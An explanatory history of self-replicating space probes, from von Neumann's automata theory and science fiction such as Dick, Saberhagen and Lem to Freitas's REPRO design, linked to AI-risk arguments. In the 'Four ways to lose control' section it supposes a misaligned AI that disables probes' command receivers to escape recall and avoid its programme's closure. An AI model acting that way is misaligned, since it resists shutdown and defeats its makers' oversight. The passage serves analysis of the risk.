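# From von Neumann probes to AI-risk arguments: a history of the runaway-probe idea

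## How can a machine copy itself, and how could it run out of control?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from materials it finds at other stars. Nobody has built one. In the usual scenario, a single craft leaves the Solar System, reaches another star after decades or centuries, and mines an asteroid or small moon to build several copies of itself. It launches these toward further stars, where each repeats the process. The makers pay for one launch and eventually have machines across the galaxy, but they may have no way to call them back. A radio order to stop takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and it works only if every copy receives it and carries it out.

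Science-fiction writers, spacecraft designers, astronomers arguing about extraterrestrials and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have all worried about spacecraft that could copy themselves. Many of them call such a craft a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself, although no known work of his proposes a spacecraft. A Bracewell probe, by contrast, is a single messenger craft that waits near another star and need not copy itself. Replication becomes runaway when the probe's makers can no longer stop it, whatever the reason.

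A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers meant it to have. The difference may do little harm while people can still correct the system or switch it off, but a great deal once they cannot. A rogue AI acts outside its makers' control and against their wishes. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject worry most about a rogue superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Some of them add that such a system could leave Earth, and that people could then never recall, catch or stop it and its copies. That claim depends on some facts about self-copying machines, a subject whose theory begins with von Neumann.

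### The puzzle von Neumann set himself

Von Neumann presented his argument in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He returned to it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. These were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which the logician Arthur Burks edited from a typescript full of gaps. The recording used to make the typescript no longer exists, so some of the wording is Burks's.

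Living things reproduce, and over evolutionary time their descendants have grown more complex, but machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. This seems reasonable, because a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of the product as well as the means to assemble it. On this view, complexity is lost at every step, and a machine could never make another as complex as itself.

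Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the complexity of an object's operations rather than its structure, and he admitted that the concept was vague. He proposed that machines can make only simpler machines unless they have more than some threshold number of parts. Above that threshold, a machine can make others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive", by which he meant growth in complexity rather than in numbers. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, but said that he had no good estimate.

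How hard it is for a machine to build a copy of itself from parts depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are too large, the problem becomes trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a second robot that is complete except for that fuse. If the parts are single atoms, the details of physics and chemistry obscure the problem. Von Neumann chose components about as complex as a switch, a girder or an idealised muscle, and acknowledged that the choice was a matter of common sense.

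### Constructor, copier, controller, description

He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of these parts. The machine has three working units, which he labelled A, B and C, and carries a description.

A is the constructor. Given a description of any machine, it collects the right parts and assembles that machine. Von Neumann modeled it on Alan Turing's universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine given its description, but he wanted the output to be machines instead of marks on a tape. A machine that can build any machine from a description, including itself, is a universal constructor.

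B, the copier, duplicates any description it is given, regardless of what the description means. The Hixon lecture compares B to an office device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.

C is the controller, which switches A and B on in the right order, joins their products together and cuts the result loose.

The description of a machine X, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X), is a physical object made of the same parts as everything else. In the Illinois version, it is a chain of rigid pieces in which a joint with a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.

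Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself, and attach φ(A + B + C) to it. One cycle runs as follows:

1. C starts B, which duplicates the description.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy of the description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches another copy of the description to the new machine and releases the pair.

The product that floats away, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), is the same as what began the cycle. None of the three units can reproduce on its own. The constructor only builds what a description specifies, the copier only duplicates descriptions, and the controller only switches, ties and cuts.

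The standard objection to a self-copying machine is that it leads to an infinite regress. A machine that builds itself from a description must contain that description, so the description must also describe itself, and that further description needs describing in turn. In the coding von Neumann used in his later manuscript, a machine that fills N squares of a grid needs a description at least 2N + 12 squares long, so a machine of 1,000 squares needs a description of at least 2,012. If the description also had to cover itself, it would have to account for 3,012 squares and would need 6,036. Covering the machine and this longer description would take 14,084, and so on without end.

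The solution is to use the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier then duplicates it without interpreting it. The description has to specify only A, B and C, not itself, because the new machine gets its description from the copier. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, just as a photocopier can copy a book without a plan of it. Von Neumann singled out this copying step as the one that defeats the rule that a maker must be more complex than its product.

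The design may also seem circular because the description mentions C and C handles the description. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann answers that A, B and C can be completely specified, in terms that apply to any X, before X is chosen to be A + B + C.

Von Neumann thought a machine would probably fail if it tried to copy itself by examining its own parts instead of using a description. It would have to prod each working part to examine it, and the part would react, perhaps disturbing others not yet inspected. A description avoids this problem because it doesn't react while the machine copies it. He also expected a machine that inspected itself to run into logical paradoxes of self-reference.

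### What a change to the description does

The scheme has room for a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine. If the description covers A + B + C + D, each cycle produces a new D along with a new copier-constructor. D can do useful work, as a drill, a telescope, or a factory for something else, but it could as easily be a weapon.

Von Neumann then asked what happens when one element changes at random. A change in A, B or C themselves usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C produces offspring that differ from the parent and are probably sterile. But a change in the part that covers D is a heritable mutation, because the offspring reproduces as well as its parent did, and it and all its descendants make a different by-product, D′. He judged that a random change would most probably be lethal. He also compared the description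 to a gene, but cautioned that a natural gene probably holds only cues and no complete plan. The biologist Sydney Brenner made the same distinction between plan and machinery. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes his remark that the genetic code script holds "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

Von Neumann saw this openness to change as part of what defines self-reproduction. Crystals also make more of themselves, so he suggested reserving the term for systems that can pass on alterations. By that definition, a self-reproducing machine can change over generations, which makes it harder to keep its descendants following their original instructions.

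### Two models, and what they established

The machine in the reservoir is the kinematic model, which Burks named for its concern with movement and contact. Burks pieced together its list of eight parts from listeners' notes on lectures given in June 1948: four that produce or combine signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts on command, a device that welds and a device that cuts. Von Neumann left energy out and thought he might add a battery later. He never turned the model into mathematics. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that this would have been hard because it required exact rules for how parts drift, collide and get recognised. It would also have been not very rewarding, since those rules would complicate the logic and still be too crude to teach anyone physics.

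The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested a cleaner setting, which became the cellular model. It is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each tick of a common clock, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own present state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Most of the others carry signals in some direction or combine signals that meet, and a few occur only briefly while a blank cell is changing to another state. A "machine" is a pattern of non-blank cells.

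Nothing moves in this world, so the parent builds by changing cells in place. It extends a path of signal-carrying cells, called the constructing arm, into a blank area and sends pulses down it that change the cells at its tip one after another. The offspring stays inactive until it is complete, because an active, half-built machine could interfere with its own construction. Then the parent sends a single starting pulse and withdraws the arm. Burks remarks that even moving an object means making a copy of it in the new place and destroying the original.

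Von Neumann and Burks proved that the 29-state grid can contain a universal constructor. Given a suitable coded description, this constructor will build any machine that starts out inert. If its tape holds its own description, it builds a second constructor, copies the tape and starts the new machine. Von Neumann left the design unfinished when he stopped work on it around 1953, and Burks corrected errors in the manuscript and supplied the missing parts.

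Self-copying by itself can be trivial. Burks imagines a grid where each cell is 0 or 1 and turns to 1 whenever a neighbour is 1, so a single 1 "reproduces" across the grid. To exclude such cases, he requires that the self-copying machine also be a universal computer, able to carry out any computation that a machine can perform. The machine in the 29-state grid meets this requirement. Taylor and Dorin's history chapter *From Idea to Reality* puts the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells and dates the first computer implementation, a somewhat simplified one, to 1995.

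So the proof removes the logical objection by assuming away most of what an engineer would worry about. The cells and the power to change them are taken as given. As Taylor and Dorin note, the design has no means of self-maintenance, so outside damage would easily stop it. The NASA study's *Theoretical Background* section adds that all the cells must stay synchronized, however far apart they are, and that the system is highly susceptible to signal errors. The design also depends on the building site being blank, because the constructor has no general way to find out what an unfamiliar cell contains.

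The largest of these gaps concerns closure, the condition that a replicating system can make or obtain every material, part and process it needs. The reservoir model has closure by assumption, since finished switches and muscles float past until the machine catches the right one. A probe at another star would find rock, ice and sunlight, and would have to make its own switches, along with the machines that make switches. If it can produce everything except one type of computer chip, it can copy itself only until the chips it brought along run out. This dependence is a weakness in a design for exploration, but it could also limit runaway replication.

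### How quickly copies add up

Self-copying does not necessarily lead to explosive growth in numbers, as von Neumann's own schemes show. In the Illinois version, the copier turns one description into two. The constructor uses up one as it works and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no description left and cannot start again. Burks points out that the copier would have to make three copies for both parent and offspring to be able to reproduce. The later manuscript similarly distinguishes machines that each build one successor and then stop from machines that keep building. If each machine stops after one successor, twenty cycles leave 21 machines, only one of them active.

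With the other kind the number doubles. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss planting a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, a seed being the small starting package from which a replicating factory grows. Take a self-copying machine of that mass and suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that every machine makes one copy of itself a year and that none wears out. After n years there are 2ⁿ machines:

| Years | Machines | Total mass |
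|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 tons |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100,000 tons |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million tons |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 107 billion tons |

Another thirty years of doubling would require more mass than the Moon contains. Real growth would stop long before that, as ore, energy or room ran out. Probes spreading among the stars would face a further limit. Because their speed is finite, the volume of space they can reach grows only as the cube of the elapsed time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow it.

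Self-copying machines are easiest to stop early. If the population starts with one machine and doubles every year, the makers can end the process after the first year by switching off two machines. By year 20 there are more than a million. If the makers then destroy 999 of every 1,000, about 1,050 survive, and ten years later there are again more than a million. If they instead destroy 40 per cent of the population each year after it has doubled, it still grows by a fifth annually, or about sixfold in a decade. To make it shrink, they have to destroy more than half every year.

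### Four ways to lose control

The arithmetic is the same whatever started the trouble, but the causes differ, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

Unbounded growth is the simplest case. The machine works as designed and its purpose is harmless, but the design lacks an effective limit. Von Neumann's scheme lets a builder fix in advance how many copies a machine makes. Suppose engineers program a lunar factory to stop after its thousandth copy, but every copy starts its own count from zero. Because the limit applies only to each factory's own copies, the total keeps growing until factories fill the Moon. The best-known version is Eric Drexler's "gray goo", tiny replicators that consume the living world as they multiply.

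Copying errors can make a descendant's design faulty even if the original was sound. Suppose a probe's description includes a rule against mining any planet that bears life, and radiation damages the rule in one copy. All of that copy's descendants will lack it. In von Neumann's analysis, most random damage ends the line, but damage that spares the copying machinery is inherited. He also saw that independent lines of machines could come into conflict, and that natural selection might then act on them.

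Checking a machine for errors helps only up to a point. In the discussion after the Hixon lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that any mechanism could have a correction ready for every possible disturbance. Von Neumann replied that one can always build a second machine to monitor the first and perhaps correct its errors, but conceded that nothing would check the second machine's own errors. Adding a third machine to check the second would leave the third unchecked.

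A machine can also run out of control without any fault, by faithfully carrying out harmful instructions. A government at war might make D a weapon and order its replicators to destroy all industry outside its borders. If the government then fell and nobody else held the codes to stop them, the machines would carry on. Fred Saberhagen's fictional berserkers, self-replicating machines that destroy life, are the classic example. Accurate copying, the remedy for inherited error, makes this case worse because it passes the harmful order intact to every generation.

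Deliberate escape requires a different sort of machine. Freitas and Gilbreath write that von Neumann's constructor follows its instructions "without really understanding what it is doing", and a device like that cannot plan an escape. A misaligned AI in charge of a fleet of survey probes could. Its makers might want useful maps, but training might leave it with the goal of completing as many surveys as possible. If it learned that they intended to close the programme, it could work out that closure would mean fewer surveys and launch its remaining craft with their command receivers disabled. This would require three things that von Neumann's theory does not supply: a goal that recall would frustrate, some understanding of what the makers can do, and the ability to plan around them.

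The categories can overlap. A copying error might delete a limit on growth, for instance, and an escaping AI might remove it on purpose. The AI differs from the other cases because a machine that means to stay free can anticipate countermeasures. A missing limit, a damaged rule or a bad order does not change in response to the engineers trying to deal with it, though they may still be too late. The AI could escape without copying itself, but each copy it made would be one more craft to find.

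## How did fiction come to imagine machines that outlive and attack their makers?

Writers worried about machines that reproduce long before von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had written it. He applied the argument of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. The pocket watch, he wrote, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He concluded that we are "creating our own successors".

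Butler's machines still need people to reproduce, though he allows that they might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. Because people build machines, fuel them, mend them and melt them down, he expects machines to treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs. But he then calls for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun. The letter is satirical, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant. Still, he had noticed that people could lose control of machines simply by depending on them too much to stop making them, without any unbounded growth, copying error, harmful instruction or deliberate escape.

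Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920, English translation 1923) introduced the word "robot" and gave the machines a reason to attack. Its robots are artificial people grown from a synthetic living substance, and a company on an island sells them by the thousand as cheap labour. Robots do most of the factory's work, but only the managers have the formula for the substance. Helena, a campaigner who marries the general manager, wants the robots to be more human, and the head of research secretly alters a few hundred of them. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes Radius, who will lead the revolt: "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." The robots win easily, partly because people have been using them as soldiers. They kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

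The robots' revolt is closest to deliberate escape, since they want to be free of their makers and act on it. But their victory also ends their replication. Helena has burned the formula, the best robots last about twenty years, and Alquist cannot work out how to make more. In von Neumann's terms, the robots have the constructor but have lost the description. In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin liken the fight over the formula to a struggle for the robots' DNA. They add in *The Next Evolution* that, of the early writers they discuss, only Čapek took much interest in whether people could control how robots reproduce. In the play, that control comes too late to help anyone, since it dooms the robots only after they have killed their makers.

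### Machines that breed without people

Robot rebellion has since become a common plot, as Higbie notes in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*. In the American pulp magazines that Taylor and Dorin survey, however, machines more often outlive people than rise against them. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines stop needing human mechanics, reproduce, and then design their own offspring, until humanity dies out as a past stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), people and machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a cleverer machine to fight them, which leads to a still cleverer one, and the last of the series drives the invaders off, but by then no people are left. The robots in Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939) also outlive humanity, but they corrode without managing to build more of their kind.

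In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a people on another planet build a thinking machine and set it to improve itself. It looks after them so well that they become helpless and start to worship it. It then chooses to leave for their own good, without giving them a say, so that they will live independently again.

In A. E. van Vogt's *M 33 in Andromeda* (1943), human explorers use a self-reproducing machine that manufactures torpedoes to defeat a hostile intelligence the size of a galaxy. The story put a self-replicating space weapon in print five years before von Neumann's Hixon lecture, and the weapon does what its makers want.

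### Dick's weapons and factories

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), an army lets its weapons reproduce and loses track of them. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when United Nations forces release "claws", metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt by body warmth. Automatic factories deep underground make the claws, and people leave the factories to run themselves because the claws are too dangerous to be near. UN soldiers wear a wristband whose radiation disables any claw that comes close. Some soldiers dislike the weapon but see no alternative, and one says of the Russians, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have."

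The factories then start designing new models that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear. When soldiers take pity on one and let it into a bunker, it lets in hundreds more. The new models have lead linings, so the wristbands no longer work. A soldier who has survived an attack on the Soviet lines explains that the claws are still "carrying out the original idea", which was to track down life.

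Most of the damage in the story comes from a harmful instruction, as the soldier's remark suggests. But the instruction alone would not have killed the UN troops, because their wristbands protected them. They died because the factories changed the claws' design while keeping their purpose, and whoever designed the wristband had assumed that later claws would resemble the early ones. A copying error could have had a similar effect by chance, but the factories made the changes deliberately, and much faster than copying errors would have.

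At the end of the story, Major Hendricks, a wounded American officer, has access to a one-seat rocket that can reach the secret UN base on the Moon. He lets a woman called Tasso take it and tells her how to signal the base, because she has promised to send help. Then a line of identical Tassos comes toward him across the ash, and he realizes that she is one of the claws. His one comfort is that the claws have begun to arm against each other, since Tasso carried a bomb that one factory had designed to destroy the other factories' models.

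The automatic factories in Dick's *Autofac* (1955) have the harmless job of supplying people with goods. They continue after a war, and will not give up control when the survivors want to run things themselves. The survivors provoke the factories into fighting over scarce tungsten, but one factory turns out to be firing pellets into the air. *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), on the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams, quotes the scene in which a pellet splits open and metal specks smaller than ants spill out and begin to build a copy of the factory. One character guesses that some pellets may be fast enough to leave Earth, giving "autofac networks throughout the whole universe". The factories' growth is unbounded because their design includes no way to detect when people have enough goods.

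The idea also appeared in Soviet fiction. In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor releases a small self-copying robot on a desert island with a supply of metal, so that its descendants will compete and evolve into better weapons. According to Taylor and Dorin, the story ends when a large robot crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth. The crab attacks because its ancestors survived by collecting metal, not out of hostility. Of all these stories, this one comes closest to von Neumann's point about inherited changes, although the inventor wanted the changes.

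### Saberhagen's berserkers

Fred Saberhagen invented the berserker in the early summer of 1962, at home in Chicago, while writing a story about a checkers-playing computer made of small boxes and coloured beads. He needed something dangerous for his hero to defeat with it, and he recalls in *The Berserker Story* (1977) that he typed out the description of the enemy without conscious deliberation. Frederik Pohl, editor of the magazine *Worlds of If*, bought the story for $50. He liked the berserker ship better than the game and urged Saberhagen to write a series.

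*Without a Thought*, first published as *Fortress Ship* in January 1963, opens with an automated warship "set by its long-dead masters to destroy anything that lived". It is one of many left over from a war between unknown interstellar empires. Its cross-section is nearly as large as New Jersey, and it can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. The builders meant it as a "random factor", to be turned loose in enemy territory to do whatever damage it could. People in the story believe that the decay of radioactive atoms in a block buried inside the ship determines its tactics, so that no opponent, human or electronic, can predict them.

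The berserker also has a weapon that takes away the ability to plan, in both brains and computers, without the victim noticing. Only three ships attacking together have a chance against it, and one is hours away. While they wait, the berserker proposes a simplified game of checkers with Del Murray, the pilot of a small fighter. The other crew realise that the game is a test. If Del plays badly, the berserker will know his mind has gone and that it can attack. Del has prepared a box for each position in the game, filled with beads whose colours stand for possible moves. His trained animal draws a bead, makes the move, and after every loss throws away the beads it used. Discarding these beads gradually makes the play perfect, although nobody aboard can think. The third ship arrives, and the humans destroy the berserker.

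The first berserker was not a self-replicating machine. Nothing in this story makes a copy of itself, and the berserker is weaker than it was a thousand years before because it has not repaired the damage that has built up.

According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, a website about pulp fiction, the first story is minor and the series really gets going with *Goodlife* (December 1963), about a man whom a berserker has raised to hate other humans. The machines call human collaborators "goodlife" and kill them when they are no longer needed. In *Stone Place* (1965), the machines fight as a fleet, with a command that can misjudge its enemy and regroup. The 1967 collection *Berserker* gathered eleven stories, linked by the reports of a historian from the Carmpan, an alien species that helps humanity without fighting.

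In 1977 Saberhagen wrote that the berserkers had secret automated bases where they repaired and improved themselves and built more of their kind. He gives this as his explanation of how a long series could avoid using up its villains. Pohl had worried that *Stone Place* would finish them off, but Saberhagen writes that "The metal killers came back from near-extinction as briskly as dandelions." Replication suited a magazine writer who had to produce another story. It also made the berserkers far more dangerous, because destroying one, or even a whole fleet, no longer ended the threat.

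Later books filled in the history. A people called the Builders made the berserkers during Earth's Stone Age to exterminate their rivals, the Red Race. The berserkers did so, and soon afterwards exterminated the Builders. The books leave open whether the Builders never properly exempted themselves from attack or a malfunction removed the exemption. The 1993 novel *Berserker Kill* revealed that a few Builders had survived in suspended animation.

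### Do the berserkers rebel?

Little in the stories suggests that the Builders died in a rebellion by their machines. In the 1963 story, the Builders are already dead, of causes Saberhagen doesn't mention, and their machine is still following its "basic command" after the war that prompted it has ended. The command covers anything alive, so a berserker that met its own Builders would have had to kill them to obey it.

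The later history does little to change this. If the Builders forgot to exempt themselves, they died because they had written a harmful instruction carelessly. If a malfunction removed the exemption and later berserkers inherited the fault, copying error was part of the cause. In neither case did a berserker decide to pursue its own goals instead of serving the Builders.

A berserker behaves much as a rogue AI might. It learns languages, sets traps, bargains, recruits collaborators and resists every attempt to stop it. Whether it is obedient or misaligned would matter little to a commander fighting it, but matters more to whoever builds the next machine. The makers of a misaligned AI might have prevented the disaster by specifying or training its goal better. In the first berserker story, the makers intended the goal, so better engineering would only have made the machine pursue it more reliably.

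The radioactive block does not make the machine free either, because it randomizes only how the berserker attacks, not whether it aims to. This randomness can even work against the berserker. At one point the machine holds back when an attack would certainly have succeeded, perhaps because its strategy puts unpredictability above almost everything else.

Dick's claws develop into new kinds, each made in a different factory, and the kinds become enemies. Saberhagen's berserkers also improve their designs, but they generally cooperate, and destroying life remains their common purpose for thousands of years. Dick's humans can hope that the machines will destroy one another, while Saberhagen's mostly have to defeat the berserkers themselves.

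### Lem's swarm

The machines in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) have no purpose at all. The spaceship of the title lands on a desert planet, Regis III, to find out what happened to its sister ship. The missing crew are dead, and before they died something wiped their memories and left them as helpless as infants. The danger comes from clouds of tiny metal "flies". Each fly can do almost nothing alone, but a swarm produces magnetic fields strong enough to erase a human memory or scramble a computer.

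A biologist on board, Lauda, works out a likely history. Millions of years earlier, a ship from another civilisation landed on Regis III. Its crew died, but its robots could repair and reproduce themselves, and they began to compete for energy and materials. The large, intelligent machines lost because they needed too much power, while small, simple ones could run on sunlight and gather into a swarm only when threatened. The planet's land animals died out too.

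On Lauda's account, this is runaway through copying error in the broad sense that designs varied and the ones that lasted had descendants. Nobody instructed the flies to attack people, and they have no plan to leave the planet. They respond to a threat as a nest of wasps would. The humans send out the Cyclops, their most powerful fighting machine, but the swarm scrambles its electronic brain and the humans have to destroy it. Rohan, the officer whose point of view the novel follows, eventually concludes that people should leave the planet alone.

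In the novel, machines become more dangerous without becoming more intelligent. The claws in Dick's story improve by getting better at understanding and deceiving people, whereas the machines on Regis III lost their intelligence as they evolved because it was a burden. The swarm resembles the berserker's mind weapon, since both can disable human and electronic brains, but this is probably a coincidence, because Lem was writing in Poland only a year after Saberhagen's story came out in an American magazine.

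### Later probes

From the late 1970s, several novelists with scientific training took up the subject. Gregory Benford, a physicist, began a series with *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) in which machine civilisations dominate the galaxy. In the later books they hunt the surviving humans more or less as vermin. These machines have societies and interests of their own, and are not leftover weapons following a dead maker's orders. If their remote ancestors escaped from anyone, it happened too long ago to matter much.

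In David Brin's *Lungfish* (1986), human explorers find the wreckage of an ancient war in the asteroid belt, where self-replicating probes from different civilisations had fought over what to do with the Solar System. Some were killers, but others had come to make contact, protect young species or plant colonies. A few damaged survivors are still in hiding. Here the berserker is one competitor among several, so other machines may be able to stop it. Brin, an astrophysicist, had already reviewed the scientific arguments about extraterrestrials, including the suggestion that berserkers explain their absence.

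In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), killer machines distract people with false messages, then destroy Earth. Rival machines rescue a small number of survivors and enforce a law that condemns any civilisation responsible for self-replicating killers. In the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), children from Earth set out to punish the civilisation that was responsible. Saberhagen's builders were long dead by the time humans met their weapon, whereas Bear made responsibility for the machines central to the plot and asked whether the right people would be punished.

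Alastair Reynolds, who worked as an astronomer, gave his machines an almost kind motive. The Inhibitors of *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels destroy species that spread among the stars. They do this to keep the galaxy manageable until it collides with the Andromeda galaxy, billions of years from now, so that some life will survive. They are mostly not conscious, having found that they work better without consciousness. Reynolds also invented the "greenfly", terraforming machines of human origin that break up planets in one solar system after another and turn them into habitats full of vegetation. The greenfly have no malice, but they grow without limit like the machines in *Autofac*, producing plants instead of consumer goods.

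### What the writers took from scientists

The best evidence of von Neumann's direct influence comes from Benford. He told Centauri Dreams that when Ben Bova, then editor of the magazine OMNI, asked him for a scientifically serious story, he thought of von Neumann's ideas about self-replication. He wrote *Dark Sanctuary* (May 1979), in which an asteroid miner comes under laser fire, suspects pirates, and finds an alien cylinder seven kilometres long.

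Saberhagen's 1977 essay does not credit any scientist with the idea of the berserker. He thought he had invented the war machine that nobody can switch off, but later conceded that Theodore Sturgeon had probably done so first, in *There Is No Defense* (1948). The boxes and beads in his story seem more likely to have come from science. Donald Michie, a British researcher, built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes and coloured beads in 1961. Martin Gardner described the method in Scientific American in March 1962, a few months before Saberhagen began his story. Gardner's column is a plausible source, although Saberhagen's essay does not mention it.

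Dick may have heard of von Neumann's work, but the similarity of their ideas does not prove it. Dick's agent received *Autofac* in October 1954, before the best-known popular account of that work, by the mathematician John Kemeny, appeared in *Scientific American* in April 1955. Butler, Čapek and van Vogt all wrote before von Neumann had lectured on the subject.

According to a popular story, the black monoliths in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) were self-replicating probes from the beginning. The physicist Michio Kaku has said that Stanley Kubrick cut an opening in which scientists explained this. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no mention of replication in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the film. Clarke's monoliths first copy themselves in the sequel, *2010*, which he wrote in 1982, after engineers had begun publishing designs for such probes.

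Influence in the other direction, from fiction to science, is just as hard to establish. Michael Arbib, a computer scientist, suggested self-replicating probes in a scientific paper in 1974 and asked what would happen if they began to mutate. Saberhagen's collection had come out seven years earlier, and van Vogt's *The Voyage of the Space Beagle*, in which replicating factories eventually fill a galaxy, had come out in 1950. Freitas and Merkle say that Arbib may have got the idea from one of these books, but that nobody knows.

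## Who proposed self-replicating spacecraft, and what did the designs say about control?

The idea of a spacecraft that reproduces is older than von Neumann's theory. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes about ten miles across in which thousands of people would live permanently in space. The inhabitants would build more globes, and some would eventually set out for other stars. In *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin credit Bernal with the first proposal for a self-reproducing spacecraft. Because the people aboard would build each new globe themselves, they could have stopped the copying whenever they liked.

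Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer, proposed an uncrewed craft in a 1960 paper in *Nature*. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, summarises his argument that the best way to make contact depends on how far apart civilisations are. If they are about ten light-years apart, radio works well. At a thousand light-years, the delays and the difficulty of finding each other make contact practically impossible. At around a hundred, the best messenger is an automatic probe that parks near a planet and listens. When it picks up a radio transmission, it sends the same message back to attract attention, and language lessons follow. A Bracewell probe does not copy itself, so a fault in one could not spread through copying.

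According to Freitas and Merkle, Michael Arbib was the first to suggest in the scientific literature, in a 1974 paper, that the probes should copy themselves. He imagined a machine that builds itself out of interstellar gas and reproduces each time it has travelled a fixed distance from home. He wrote that this would produce a sphere of machines moving outward at a constant density. Taylor and Dorin explain that the idea was attractive because the machines would maintain their density by reproducing, whereas a radio signal weakens as it spreads.

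Arbib's rule would have produced unbounded growth, not the constant density he expected, even if the machines copied themselves without mutation. Suppose every machine makes one copy at each stop and both then travel on. Between the tenth stop and the twentieth, the number of machines grows 1,024-fold while the area of the sphere they are spread over grows only fourfold, so the machines end up 256 times as crowded. To keep the density constant, they would have to reproduce less and less often as they got farther from home. Arbib was speculating in a few sentences, not designing anything.

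Several writers took up the idea in the next few years. Nigel Calder discussed replicating spacecraft in *Spaceships of the Mind* (1978) and Chris Boyce did so in *Extraterrestrial Encounter* (1979), though Freitas thought both treatments cursory. The physicist Paul Davies suggested sending out seeds that would grow into hybrids of machine and organism on a suitable planet, with eyes, ears and a radio antenna for reporting home. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined one or two solar-powered robots multiplying across a desert on Earth until they formed a power station.

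### How von Neumann's name became attached

Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann described a self-replicating machine for interstellar exploration or communication. The probes are named after him because later writers borrowed his theory. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, used the probes to argue that extraterrestrials do not exist. He started from von Neumann's universal constructor and in 1980 called the spacecraft "von Neumann probes". Freitas and Merkle also cite Boyce's book for the name, so Tipler may not have been the first to use it.

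Freitas and Merkle object to naming the probes after von Neumann, partly because engineers have used "von Neumann machine" since the 1940s for the ordinary computer that stores its program in memory. They half-seriously offer "Arbib machines" but prefer "self-replicating probes".

The name also makes the spacecraft sound better established than it is. Von Neumann's proof did not cover the engineering, and until 1980 nobody had tried to work out what a machine would need to land on an unfamiliar moon and copy itself there.

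### A starship that stops to build a factory

Robert Freitas tried to design a self-replicating spacecraft because Bracewell was sceptical. He called his craft REPRO and based it on Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, six light-years away.

REPRO is far heavier than Daedalus, mainly because it has to stop at its destination. Freitas doubled Daedalus's payload to about 1,000 tons to make room for the reproductive equipment, which doubled the fuelled craft to about 107,000 tons. That craft needs all its fuel for braking, so getting it up to speed takes a further stage about a hundred times heavier. At launch, REPRO weighs about 10.7 million tons, nearly 200 times as much as Daedalus, and 95 per cent of that is helium-3 and deuterium for its fusion engines.

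On a trip to Barnard's Star, the craft accelerates for 4 years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years, turns round and brakes for another 4. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet. Freitas chose such a planet because its atmosphere seemed the most promising source of so much fuel. A 443-ton seed lands on the moon and unpacks.

The seed carries nine kinds of robot. Miners dig ore, chemists refine it, metallurgists make alloys, fabricators turn the alloys into parts, and assemblers fit the parts together. Aerostats float in the planet's atmosphere and collect fuel. Crawlers haul, warehousers store, and computers direct the work. A few ageing repair robots and a 412-megawatt power supply come from the abandoned ship, and the seed builds everything else on site.

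To assess closure, Freitas estimated how much of each chemical element a new REPRO would need and compared this with the probable composition of the moon. The ship contains about 64,000 tons of molybdenum. Molybdenum makes up less than two parts in a million of the ore, so obtaining it accounts for about two-thirds of the digging. The robots process some 60 billion tons of ore for one probe, from a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. Freitas noted that a design using more common elements might replicate ten times faster.

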